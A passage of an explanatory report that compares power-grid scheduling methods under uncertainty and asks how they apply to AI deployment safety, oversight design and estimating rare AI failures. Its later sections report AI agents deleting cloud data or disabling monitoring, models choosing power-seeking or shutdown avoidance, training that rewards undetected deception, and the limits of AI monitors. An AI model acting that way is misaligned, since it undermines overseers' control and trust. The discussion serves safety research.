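| 0.0012 MW | 0.004% | $1,504 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 0.09 MW | 0.3% | $1,800 | $151,500 | $3,500 |
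| 0.9 MW | 2% | $3,500 | $1,001,500 | $3,500 |
| 59.7 MW | 100% | $101,500 | $50,001,500 | $3,500 |

The first row is stochastic optimisation with the recorded frequencies. In the last row, the set contains every distribution on the three outcomes. At $10,000 per MWh, committing B alone then costs $101,500, the same as in the robust problem with Γ = 4. With a radius of 0.09 MW, the operator commits B alone in the ordinary case and both plants in the blackout case.

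For a cost that changes linearly with the uncertain quantity, the worst case has a simple formula, which *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies to electricity prices:

```
worst expected cost = expected cost + radius · |change in cost per unit of price|
```

A buyer who needs 10 MWh at an average price of $50 per MWh, with a radius of $2 per MWh, should plan to spend $520 instead of $500. The extra $20 is in effect a charge for exposure to the price, at $2 for each MWh.

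### Choosing the radius

The same study tested radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and suggests choosing one by testing them on historical data. This makes sense for ordinary price changes, but it would fail in the blackout example. Over the 1,000 recorded days, B alone costs $1,500 a day and never runs short, while B and C together cost $3,500. A test on these records would therefore favor a radius of zero.

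A large radius can cause the opposite problem. *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a planner has 1.5 units of generating capacity and can buy more. Demand is usually 1, 1.5 or 2 units, but there is a 1% chance that it is 4. With a radius of 0.15, the opponent moves 7.5% of the probability from 2 to 4, which raises the chance of 4 units to 8.5%. The planner then buys 1.5 units of extra capacity instead of 0.5.

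This happens because the Wasserstein distance limits how much probability moves and how far, but not the factor by which a small probability can grow. Shen and colleagues add a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes large relative changes:

```
Σs q(s) · log( q(s) / π(s) )
```

Here π(s) is the original probability of scenario s and q(s) is the altered one. With this measure added, the worst-case probability of the extreme event was 4.8%.

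Whether 8.5% is excessive depends on the data behind the original 1%. If that estimate came from one event in 100 independent days, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event's probability would be about 4.7%, so 8.5% looks too cautious and 4.8% about right. If it came from ten events in 1,000 days, the limit would be about 1.7%, and both figures would be too high.

The divergence becomes infinite if q(s) is positive where π(s) is zero, so an unprecedented event with no probability in the original distribution can't receive any. In the blackout example, the operator would commit B alone unless someone added a 60 MW excess to the data by hand. Shen and colleagues include extreme scenarios in their original distribution for this reason.

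### Limiting how often a shortage occurs

A chance constraint requires a plan to work with at least a given probability:

```
P( no shortage )  ≥  1 − ε
```

The operator then chooses the cheapest plan that meets this requirement. *A Modified Benders Decomposition for Chance-Constrained Unit Commitment with N-1 Security* (Sundar, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2017) applies such constraints to individual plants. Each plant covers a fixed share of the total error in the wind forecast, and its reserve must be large enough to do so with probability 1 − ε. If errors follow a normal distribution, this becomes an ordinary reserve requirement. For example, a plant that covers 20% of an error with a standard deviation of 100 MW needs 47 MW of reserve for ε = 1%.

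Chance constraints suit existing practice because European operators already size some of their reserves by probability. But they limit only how often a shortage occurs, not how bad it is. With ε = 0.5%, B alone satisfies the constraint in the 1,000-day example, since p is below about 0.3%. The operator would choose it whether the shortage cost $100,000 or $50 million.

Sundar and colleagues also leave out what happens after a violation, and they assume that a large plant failure won't coincide with a large wind error. That assumption is reasonable if the two are unrelated, but a storm can cause both.

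### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size of losses into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. By contrast, value at risk is only the cost at which that worst fraction begins. If γ is the fraction, a solver can calculate CVaR as

```
CVaR = minimum over η of [ η + (1/γ) · Σs π(s)·max(0, cost(s) − η) ]
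```

The best value of η is the value at risk. The second term adds the average amount by which costs in the worst fraction of cases exceed it. This form avoids the extra on-or-off variables that chance constraints on scenarios generally require.

CVaR is itself a worst-case expectation, because the same number results from letting an opponent change the probabilities within limits:

```
CVaR = maximum over q of  Σs q(s)·cost(s)

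subject to   0 ≤ q(s) ≤ π(s)/γ     and     Σs q(s) = 1
```

The opponent raises the average most by moving probability to the most expensive scenarios until each reaches its limit. All the probability then lies on the scenarios that made up the worst fraction γ of the original distribution. An operator who minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% is therefore using distributionally robust optimization, with a set of distributions in which no scenario has more than 20 times its original probability.

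Suppose, as in the earlier version of the example, that a 60 MW excess has a known probability of 0.01% and unserved energy costs $10,000 per MWh. With γ = 1%, the opponent can raise this probability to 1%, so the CVaR of B alone is $2,500. The value at risk is $1,500 because it excludes costs in the worst 1% of cases. Running both plants costs $3,500 in every case, so the operator adds C only if γ is below 0.5%.

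In the 1,000-day records, however, the 60 MW excess has a probability of zero, which remains zero when multiplied by 100. CVaR makes an operator more cautious about extreme events in the data, but not about events missing from it. Yang and colleagues combine the two kinds of protection by minimizing the highest CVaR over an ambiguity set. Their model is for a generating company that has to choose its output before it knows prices.

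*Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* offers another compromise, one closer to the present day-ahead market. It keeps the single forecast but adds a cautious estimate of what customers might have to pay for unexpected demand at real-time prices. For example, 100 MW of extra demand for an hour at $1,000 per MWh would cost them $100,000. The operator multiplies the estimate by a weight that reflects how much risk is acceptable.

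### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each plan with what would have been best in hindsight:

```
regret(x,d) = K(x) + Q(x,d) − minimum over x' of [ K(x') + Q(x',d) ]
```

The operator chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With unserved energy at $10,000 per MWh, B alone has a regret of $98,000 if the excess is 60 MW, because committing both plants would have cost $3,500 instead of $101,500. The largest regret for B and C together is $3,500, when demand matches the forecast and neither plant was needed. The operator therefore commits both, as in the robust plan with Γ = 4. The two rules disagree about plant C only if unserved energy costs between $200 and $550 per MWh. In that range, the robust plan includes C and the minimax regret plan doesn't.

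Minimizing the largest regret can lead to a worse decision than relying on the forecast alone, even though regret is usually seen as a less pessimistic alternative to the worst case. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows this with the problem of where to place a service hub when the distribution of customers is uncertain. The hub that minimized the largest regret had a higher cost than the hub based on the forecast alone, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case, because regret gives missed savings in favorable cases the same weight as extra costs in bad ones.

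Kurtz and van Parys are interested in forecasts from machine learning, which are often accurate but have no useful limit on their error, so the operator can't tell how large the uncertainty set should be. They therefore look for a plan that does reasonably well at every set size. For size r, they define adversarial regret as

```
A(x,r) = worst-case cost of x over a set of size r
         − lowest worst-case cost that any plan achieves over that set
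```

The method then finds the plan with the smallest α for which

```
A(x,r)  ≤  α · φ(r)      for every r in the chosen range
```

The function φ sets how much adversarial regret is acceptable as the error grows. α limits the extra cost in dollars if φ is 1, or as a percentage if φ is the lowest achievable worst-case cost.

In the one-hour example, let r, the largest excess in the set, range from 0 to 60 MW. With φ = 1, the method selects B and C with α = $3,500. Whichever value of r is right, this plan's worst-case cost is at most $3,500 higher than that of the best plan for that value.

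This guarantee needs no probabilities, but α may be large. If so, no single plan does well at every size, and the operator still has to decide which errors to prepare for. The method reduces the need for judgment, but the operator also has to choose φ and the largest r.

### Comparing the schedules

Few studies test these methods on the same system with the same data. *Risk consideration in electricity generation unit commitment under supply and demand uncertainty* (Kazemzadeh, 2016) compared stochastic schedules that minimize CVaR with two kinds of robust schedule. The test network had 24 nodes, 32 generators, 38 lines and three wind farms. Kazemzadeh selected ten planning scenarios from 365 days of wind data and tested the schedules on the other 355 days.

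One uncertainty set gave each load a range and a budget. The other contained weighted averages of the ten scenarios, with a parameter α that makes the set larger as it gets smaller. The average daily results were:

| Schedule | Commitment and production | Shortage | Total cost with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst 5% | $737,819 | 4,877 MWh | $836,877 |
| CVaR, worst 0.5% | $779,166 | 3,280 MWh | $845,032 |
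| Robust, ranges, 20% of full budget | $767,436 | 3,548 MWh | $839,179 |
| Robust, ranges, full budget | $794,361 | 3,117 MWh | $856,953 |
| Robust, scenario averages, α = 0.5 | $766,696 | 3,521 MWh | $838,224 |
| Robust, scenario averages, α = 0.1 | $802,063 | 3,109 MWh | $864,476 |

The total costs differ by only about 3%. Their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap, although the last schedule was clearly more expensive than the three cheapest. The shortages differ more. The robust schedule with 20% of the full budget had 27% less shortage than the less cautious CVaR schedule, at almost the same total cost. The robust schedule kept two generators running all day that the CVaR schedule never used.

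Tightening CVaR from the worst 5% to the worst 0.5% reduced the shortage to slightly below that of the robust schedule and raised total cost by about 1%. The two least likely scenarios each had a probability of 1/365, so at 0.5% the opponent could raise either of them to 55%. This schedule was therefore close to a worst-case plan for the ten scenarios. In this test, the operator's chosen level of caution mattered more than whether the method was stochastic or robust.

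Kazemzadeh concluded that CVaR with a small enough γ can achieve the best combinations of cost and risk, and that the resulting schedules also performed best in the worst cases found by the robust methods. In the published version of the study, however, *Robust optimization vs. stochastic programming incorporating risk measures for unit commitment* (2017), Kazemzadeh, Ryan and Hamzeei claim an advantage only over robust schedules with less cautious settings.

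The penalty for shortages also limits how far the results apply to a real grid. Kazemzadeh set it at only $20 per MWh so that shortages would be common enough to compare. At that price, a schedule that fails to supply thousands of megawatt-hours a day can look economical. Moving from the less cautious CVaR schedule to the robust one with 20% of the full budget costs about $22 for each megawatt-hour of shortage avoided. An operator who values avoiding shortages at $10,000 per MWh would accept this, and would probably prefer one of the three most cautious schedules, whose shortages are too close to rank from this test.

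The comparison did not include a distributionally robust schedule. Sun and colleagues compared all three approaches on a microgrid with wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage, and report advantages for the distributionally robust one. Shen and colleagues studied how much wind, solar and storage to build on networks with 5 and 118 nodes, and found that the standard Wasserstein method, which is distributionally robust, was too cautious about rare extremes. These results are compatible, because a distributionally robust plan can be less cautious than a robust one and still give too much weight to a rare event. But neither study shows which method would be best for committing plants on a large grid.

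### When each method is the better choice

The 1,000-day example isn't a test of performance, but it shows how the methods respond to a possible event that has never occurred:

| Method | Plan at $10,000 per MWh | Plan with a $50 million blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic optimisation, recorded frequencies | B | B |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.5% | B | B |
| CVaR, recorded frequencies | B | B |
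| Distributionally robust, p up to 0.3% | B | B and C |
| Robust, Γ = 4 | B and C | B and C |
| Minimax regret | B and C | B and C |

Stochastic optimisation is the better choice when the records cover the events that matter, or when any event missing from them would cause only a small loss. In the first case, it avoids paying for C, which can't be worth its price there. CVaR is better when the data include the extreme events but the operator wants more protection against them than their average cost would justify.

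Robust optimisation works best when even a small shortage is disastrous and the operator knows the range of possible outcomes better than their probabilities. In the blackout case, both robust optimisation and minimax regret give the sensible plan without any records. Kurtz and van Parys's version of minimax regret is most useful when the operator doesn't know how large the range should be.

Distributionally robust optimisation does better than the other methods when the records narrow the range of probabilities but the best plan still depends on which probabilities in that range are correct. It is the only method in the table that leaves C off in the first case and commits it in the second. This result depends on the limit of 0.3%, which is sensible for 1,000 independent days. The operator would commit C in both cases with a limit of 3%, and in neither with a limit of 0.003%.

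## Whether grid methods can be carried over to AI

Every method for scheduling power plants needs decisions that the operator makes early, ways to respond later, and costs assigned to caution and to failure. A company that deploys an AI agent has a counterpart for each of these, but none is an exact match.

| Power grid | AI service | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment of plants | Permissions, safeguards and review staff fixed in advance | The company chooses them before it knows which requests will arrive, and some take weeks to change | A plant has a rated capacity in megawatts; a safeguard has no such rating for the failures it can stop |
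| Recourse | Rerouting a request, escalating it to a person, rolling back an action, withdrawing the service | The options available later depend on what the company prepared | Frequency reveals an imbalance within seconds; an AI failure can go unnoticed, and nobody can undo some actions |
| Cost of reserve | Lost usefulness, such as refusals and delays | The company pays it every day, whether or not anything goes wrong | Reserve has a market price and customers don't notice it; users notice refusals, which have no price |
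| Blackout | Severe failure | It is rare and expensive, and outsiders bear part of the cost | Operators price unserved energy per MWh; a leaked file and a deleted database have no common unit |

The source of the uncertainty also differs. In the one-hour example, only demand was uncertain, and plants B and C did what the operator ordered. An AI agent does the useful work, as a power plant does, but its behavior is also one of the main things the company can't predict. Some users will also look for requests that make the agent fail, so the opponent in robust optimisation, which is imaginary when the threat is weather, may be real for an AI company.

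### The AI decision in two stages

With these differences in mind, the company's problem can take the same form as the operator's:

```
minimise over x in X    K(x) + M[ Q(x,ω) ]

where    Q(x,ω) = minimum over y in Y(x,ω) of [ q(y) + H(y,ω) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | first-stage decisions: the agent's permissions, its filters and monitors, the number of reviewers on shift |
| X | all the options open to the company, including not deploying the agent |
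| K(x) | what these decisions cost in wages, computing and lost usefulness |
| ω | what actually happens: the requests, any attempts at misuse, and the agent's behavior |
| y | recourse, such as escalating a request or withdrawing the service |
| Y(x,ω) | the recourse still possible, given the preparations and the events |
| q(y) | the cost of the recourse, such as a late reply |
| H(y,ω) | the harm that remains after the recourse |
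| M | the rule for weighing possible outcomes |

The methods differ in their choice of M, which is an average in stochastic optimisation, a maximum in robust optimisation and a worst-case average in distributionally robust optimisation.

The formula assumes that the company knows ω when it chooses y. If a failure stays hidden for a month, the company can't choose the best response to it, and Q understates the true cost.

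A small example shows another difficulty. Suppose an agent can delete customer accounts, and on rare days it would wrongly delete thousands of them, at a cost of $5 million. For $2,000 a day, reviewers could check every deletion first. If p is the chance of such a day and c is the chance that the reviewers catch the mistake, review lowers the expected cost when

```
p · c · 5,000,000  >  2,000
```

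If c is 90%, review is worthwhile when p is above about 0.044%, or about one such day every six years. If overworked reviewers approve most of what they see and c is only 20%, p has to be above 0.2%, or one day in 500. The company has to estimate both c and p, whereas the operator deciding about plant C had to estimate only p, because C reliably supplied its 20 MW.

Robust optimisation removes p from the problem, but the answer then depends on which failures the uncertainty set allows:

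| Failures in the set | Worst case without review | Worst case with review |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or the reviewers may fail, but not both | $5,000,000 | $2,000 |
| Both may fail on the same day | $5,000,000 | $5,002,000 |

In the second row, the robust plan drops the reviewers because they add $2,000 to a worst case they can't prevent. That is a bad decision if the reviewers catch most mistakes. The company could instead plan for only one failure at a time, as the N-1 rule does, but this is reasonable only if the agent and its reviewers rarely fail together.

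### Designing for rare disasters

The most direct case for using these methods comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to make such decisions. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more freedom an AI agent has, the more structure it needs around it. It also argues that average performance is a poor guide, because rare situations can account for most of the harm. It mentions Waymo's December 2025 recall over a software fault that could make its driverless cars pass stopped school buses. A car with this fault could perform well on nearly every trip.

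They therefore want designers to treat rare disasters as inputs to the design. In the formula above, they would set M to the worst average over a set of distributions around the company's best estimate. They cite power grids as an industry that already works this way, and describe its reliability standards as worst-case reasoning that institutions have made routine. Some planners go beyond N-1 with N-1-1 studies, in which one component fails, operators make the permitted corrections, and then a second component fails.

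The procedure starts with the limits the system must never break and the losses that matter most. Designers then list the ways conditions could change, choose a type of ambiguity set, and use past periods of stress to decide how large it should be. Finally, they decide how much performance to give up for safety and set alarms that go off when the system exceeds the calculated bounds.

They also plan the fallback in advance. If the system crosses a hard threshold, it loses some of its permitted actions. After repeated breaches, it switches to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must approve its actions before they take effect. An agent that orders stock, for example, would revert to a simple rule that tops up inventory to a fixed level.

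The proposal is most convincing for limits that ordinary software can enforce. For example, a program outside the agent can block every order above a budget cap. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues point to simulated supply chains in which AI agents achieved lower costs than human teams, and stress that the results depended on such caps to prevent panic ordering. A limit written into the agent's prompt is weaker because the agent can ignore it. Dai and colleagues also consider a second AI model a weak check because it often shares the first model's training data and blind spots.

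The article acknowledges that it is conceptual and doesn't test the complete design. It favors models that generate scenarios by a deterministic process, because an auditor can replay each one. But it acknowledges that determinism doesn't make a system safe and can spread an error faster if the designers chose the wrong limits. It also warns against too much caution.

The step that relies on past periods of stress is the hardest to carry over. In the 1,000-day example, a radius of zero did best when tested on the operator's records because the worst event had never happened. A company that released its agent last month has an even shorter record.

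Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for AI that controls a power grid. He directs a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop AI systems that come with mathematical proofs. Before such a system went into service, a separate program would check a proof that its actions keep voltage and other quantities within set bounds. Like the guarantee of a robust plan, the proof would hold only while real conditions matched the mathematical model, so operators would have to keep monitoring whether they did. The approach also requires someone to express safety in equations, which is much easier for voltage than for advice to a customer.

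### Writing down what the system should do

Joshua Achiam has argued for years that AI developers should write detailed specifications. He was OpenAI's head of mission alignment and then its chief futurist before leaving the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* collects many of his statements. In 2021, Achiam wrote that "we'll get there" if AI adopts the safety practices common in other engineering fields, and that it must become normal to identify hazards, rank them and publish the analysis in a form others can follow.

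His best argument is that companies will likely hand power to AI willingly, because markets want systems that handle complex decisions with little supervision. A safety plan that depends on keeping power away from AI would then fail. He would rather have developers work through each field in detail, including how to prevent financial decisions that could cause enormous losses and how to limit the resources a system can spend on retraining itself. He has imagined hundreds of pages that set out specific behaviors and acceptable error rates.

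Achiam also helped to try one of these practices on a real product. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. The team gave each hazard a severity and a probability, which together determined what to do:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
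|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | stop | stop | stop | senior managers decide | accept after review |
| Critical | stop | stop | senior managers decide | senior managers decide | accept after review |
| Major | stop | senior managers decide | senior managers decide | accept after review | accept after review |
| Minor | accept after review | accept after review | accept | accept | accept |

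One hazard was that Codex would add more bugs when given code that already contained one. The team rated this critical and probable, a rating that meant stopping. With controls such as automatic security checks, the rating fell to critical and occasional, which left the decision to senior managers.

Another hazard was that Codex might help people build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. The rating depended on what Codex could do in 2022, and Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. Power plants' failure rates change too, but owners don't replace their plants with far more capable ones every few months.

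They also admit that the failures of such models are often poorly understood and that numerical probabilities aren't always available. This uncertainty matters most in the top row of the table, where moving from "occasional" to "improbable" changes the decision from stopping to accepting the risk after a review.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, values engineers' practices but doubts that anyone can yet apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a capable person can. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he draws on six years at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor that had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. He concedes that he is not really an expert in this kind of engineering.

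According to Byrnes, such projects succeed because the engineers know exactly what the device should do and which conditions it will face. They also understand it well enough to calculate its overall performance from the tolerances of its parts. They then run tests that produce a lot of data and compare the results with those calculations. Passing the tests isn't enough, because a difference between measurement and calculation may reveal something nobody had thought of.

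A grid operator knows much about its task in advance. The system must stay near 60 hertz, each line has a limit, and each plant has a record of breakdowns. Byrnes's contrasting case is an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have given Bezos a specification for running a cloud computing business, because that business didn't exist yet. An AGI of this kind would be valuable because it would do things nobody could specify in advance.

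Byrnes rejects the reply that developers only need to specify what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a capable system would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter, and that if it followed the spirit of the list, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. Developers don't know how to make a system reliably follow either the letter or the spirit.

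A reader replied to Byrnes that engineers could still make AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, for example by ensuring that a model resists a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes agreed but distinguished reliability from robustness, since a car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail completely in cold rain. This is a good objection to extending the test result to new conditions, but it is weaker if the company can keep the AI in the conditions it was tested in. An agent that is only allowed to look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 is much closer to a grid component than to Byrnes's imaginary founder.

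Byrnes regards the engineers' methods as the bare minimum for AGI, which would have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to take power, with no second attempt. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply them, but he guesses that the specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its individual actions.

Developers now write specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version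 drops most of the rules about style.

Achiam was right that such a document could become part of ordinary practice. Its emphasis on values also brings it closer to the kind of specification Byrnes expected, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Neither point shows that a model will follow the document under unfamiliar conditions. "Harm minimization" has no numerical target like the 60 hertz against which an engineer can check a grid's frequency.

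### How much risk other industries accept

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer applies the methods of oil refineries to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the article as the author's own view. Refinery engineers estimate the yearly probability of each accident to the nearest factor of ten and place the accident on a matrix by probability and consequences. They then compare the risk before and after protective measures. The risk that remains, called residual risk, is the risk the company accepts.

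The engineer roughly estimates that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but the astronauts know the danger and agree to it. Companies demand much lower probabilities and several layers of protection for accidents that could poison a nearby city, and they don't start an operation unless they can show that it meets the standard.

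The engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome for AI and estimates its probability using the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb, decided he would leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Even the lower survey estimate is about 17,000 times that limit.

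The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Together, these would cut a 5% risk to between 0.005% and 0.05%, still at least 17 times Compton's limit.

The engineer acknowledges that these numbers are weak. Traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. The survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. The survey also records opinions, whereas a refinery has decades of data on equipment failures.

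The argument doesn't depend on an exact probability, however. If every plausible value is above the acceptable limit, the decision is the same for all of them. The operator in the 1,000-day example could leave plant C off for a similar reason when unserved energy cost $10,000 per MWh.

Informed people disagree, however, about which values are plausible. Achiam has put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at about one in a million, which is below Compton's limit. Over a century, he says only that the chance is much less than 100%, so his view is closer to the survey than the first figure suggests. Mowshowitz objects that Achiam can't be confident enough in his own reasoning to justify a number as low as one in a million. The objection is strong because a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong could matter far more than the estimate itself.

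The engineer would prefer that developers not build superintelligence until they know how to do so safely. An AI developer can wait, but a grid operator can't, because a city can't go without electricity for years while engineers study blackouts. In the two-stage form, waiting is one of the options in X, and K(x) for that option is all the usefulness that people give up in the meantime.

### Where the views part

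Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate the probability of a rare AI failure. Achiam wants people to discuss how likely each scenario is instead of arguing about catastrophe in general. The operations researchers would use a range of probability distributions, but they still need some basis for deciding how wide that range should be. Byrnes thinks developers can learn little from safe tests about what an AGI would do once it could act freely, unless they understand it far better than they do now.

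They also differ on whether failures stay independent and within the range designers considered. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested treating a data center full of AI systems as a machine built from unreliable parts. If 99.9% of the systems behave well, those systems could watch the rest, much as other power plants can cover for one that fails. This works only if the systems don't all fail for the same reason. The reliability engineer adds that some failures, such as a shut-off valve stuck open for months, stay hidden until an emergency. Training an AI on the tests meant to catch deception can also hide a failure, because it also rewards the AI for deceiving without getting caught.

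Finally, they disagree about whether fallbacks protect people without unacceptable drawbacks. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend making the remaining risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing each safeguard's benefit against its cost. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues expect a well-designed fallback to preserve some of the system's performance as well as its safety. The reliability engineer considers fallbacks useful for today's narrower problems but doubts that any could contain a hostile superintelligence.

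## Whether the chance of a rare AI failure can be estimated

In the example with reviewers, the company could justify spending $2,000 a day if the chance of a disastrous day was above about 0.044%. To apply that rule, it has to estimate very small probabilities. Grid operators have the same difficulty with their rarest events, but they have more kinds of evidence.

### What grid operators can measure

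Grid operators have their best records on forecast errors, because every hour they can compare the actual demand, wind and sun with the previous day's forecast. An error that occurs on 1% of days turns up three or four times a year, so a few years of records give a usable estimate of its frequency. Those records are little help in estimating the frequency of an error that occurs once in 30 years.

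Outage records for individual plants can help estimate the chance of rarer events. A grid with 300 plants produces 300 plant-years of records every year, which the operator can combine. If two plants are each out of service 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are out 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. The operator can calculate this without ever having seen both out at once. Multiplying the two rates underestimates the chance if a cold spell disables many plants at once, as in Texas in February 2021.

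Surveys give estimates of the losses from some kinds of blackout, but not all. MISO's estimate is for a one-hour outage, so it is a poor guide to what people lose in three days without heating.

Grid operators therefore also have to guess at the probability of the very worst events. They have an advantage over AI companies with moderately rare events, because they can calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to count. An AI company mostly has to observe the whole system instead.

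### How many clean trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose a company runs n independent trials that represent real use, and none of them fails. The calculation that gave the operator a limit of 0.3% after 1,000 days then gives the highest plausible failure rate p, again at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05      so      p ≈ 3 / n
```

For an agent that handles a million tasks a day, the results are:

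| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

The second row uses real data from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 includes deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, and level 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at level 3 and none at level 4.

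Thirty-four flags are enough for a fair estimate of the level 3 rate, between about 0.04% and 0.09%. For level 4, the company knows only that the rate of flags on such tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000. The actual failure rate could be higher, because the monitor may miss some failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 1 in 9,000.

The result also depends on whether the company estimates the chance of harm per interaction or per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm can be improbable in one interaction and very likely over a year. It describes this as an ambiguity in the law, which defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. At a million interactions a day, a failure with a chance of 1 in 10 million per interaction would occur about 36 times a year.

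The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any answer to a request that the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. Models with similar scores on ordinary safety tests can differ tenfold or more in predicted failures.

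### Extrapolating from small tests

A test can yield more information if it measures how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Measuring it for a thousand prompts gives a thousand probabilities, even if none of the prompts produces a harmful answer during the test.

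If the harmful answer is one fixed sentence, its probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so measuring it doesn't require sampling millions of answers.

The method then extrapolates the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

```
−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)
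```

They fit the constants C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect this form. Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the formula implies that it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten:

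| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | forecast |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the results. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

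Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given danger level were better, off by an average factor of six or seven. A separate experiment tested whether a developer's standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of how often this happened were off by an average factor of about 11. The questions were multiple choice, so the results may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

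A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 may still be useful. If a safeguard is worth its price only when the failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, and the forecast is 1 in 100 million, the company can leave the safeguard out even if the forecast is 50 times too low. With an error that large, a forecast close to 1 in 10,000 doesn't help the company decide.

The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A real service may break both assumptions. The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, but they had no data to test whether the pattern continues that far.

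Newer methods need fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift sampling toward unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which ordinary sampling can't estimate in practice. It breaks the path to a failure into stages. If 1% of the samples entering each of four stages pass it, the failure has a probability of 1 in 100 million, but a few thousand samples per stage are enough to estimate it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on similar techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

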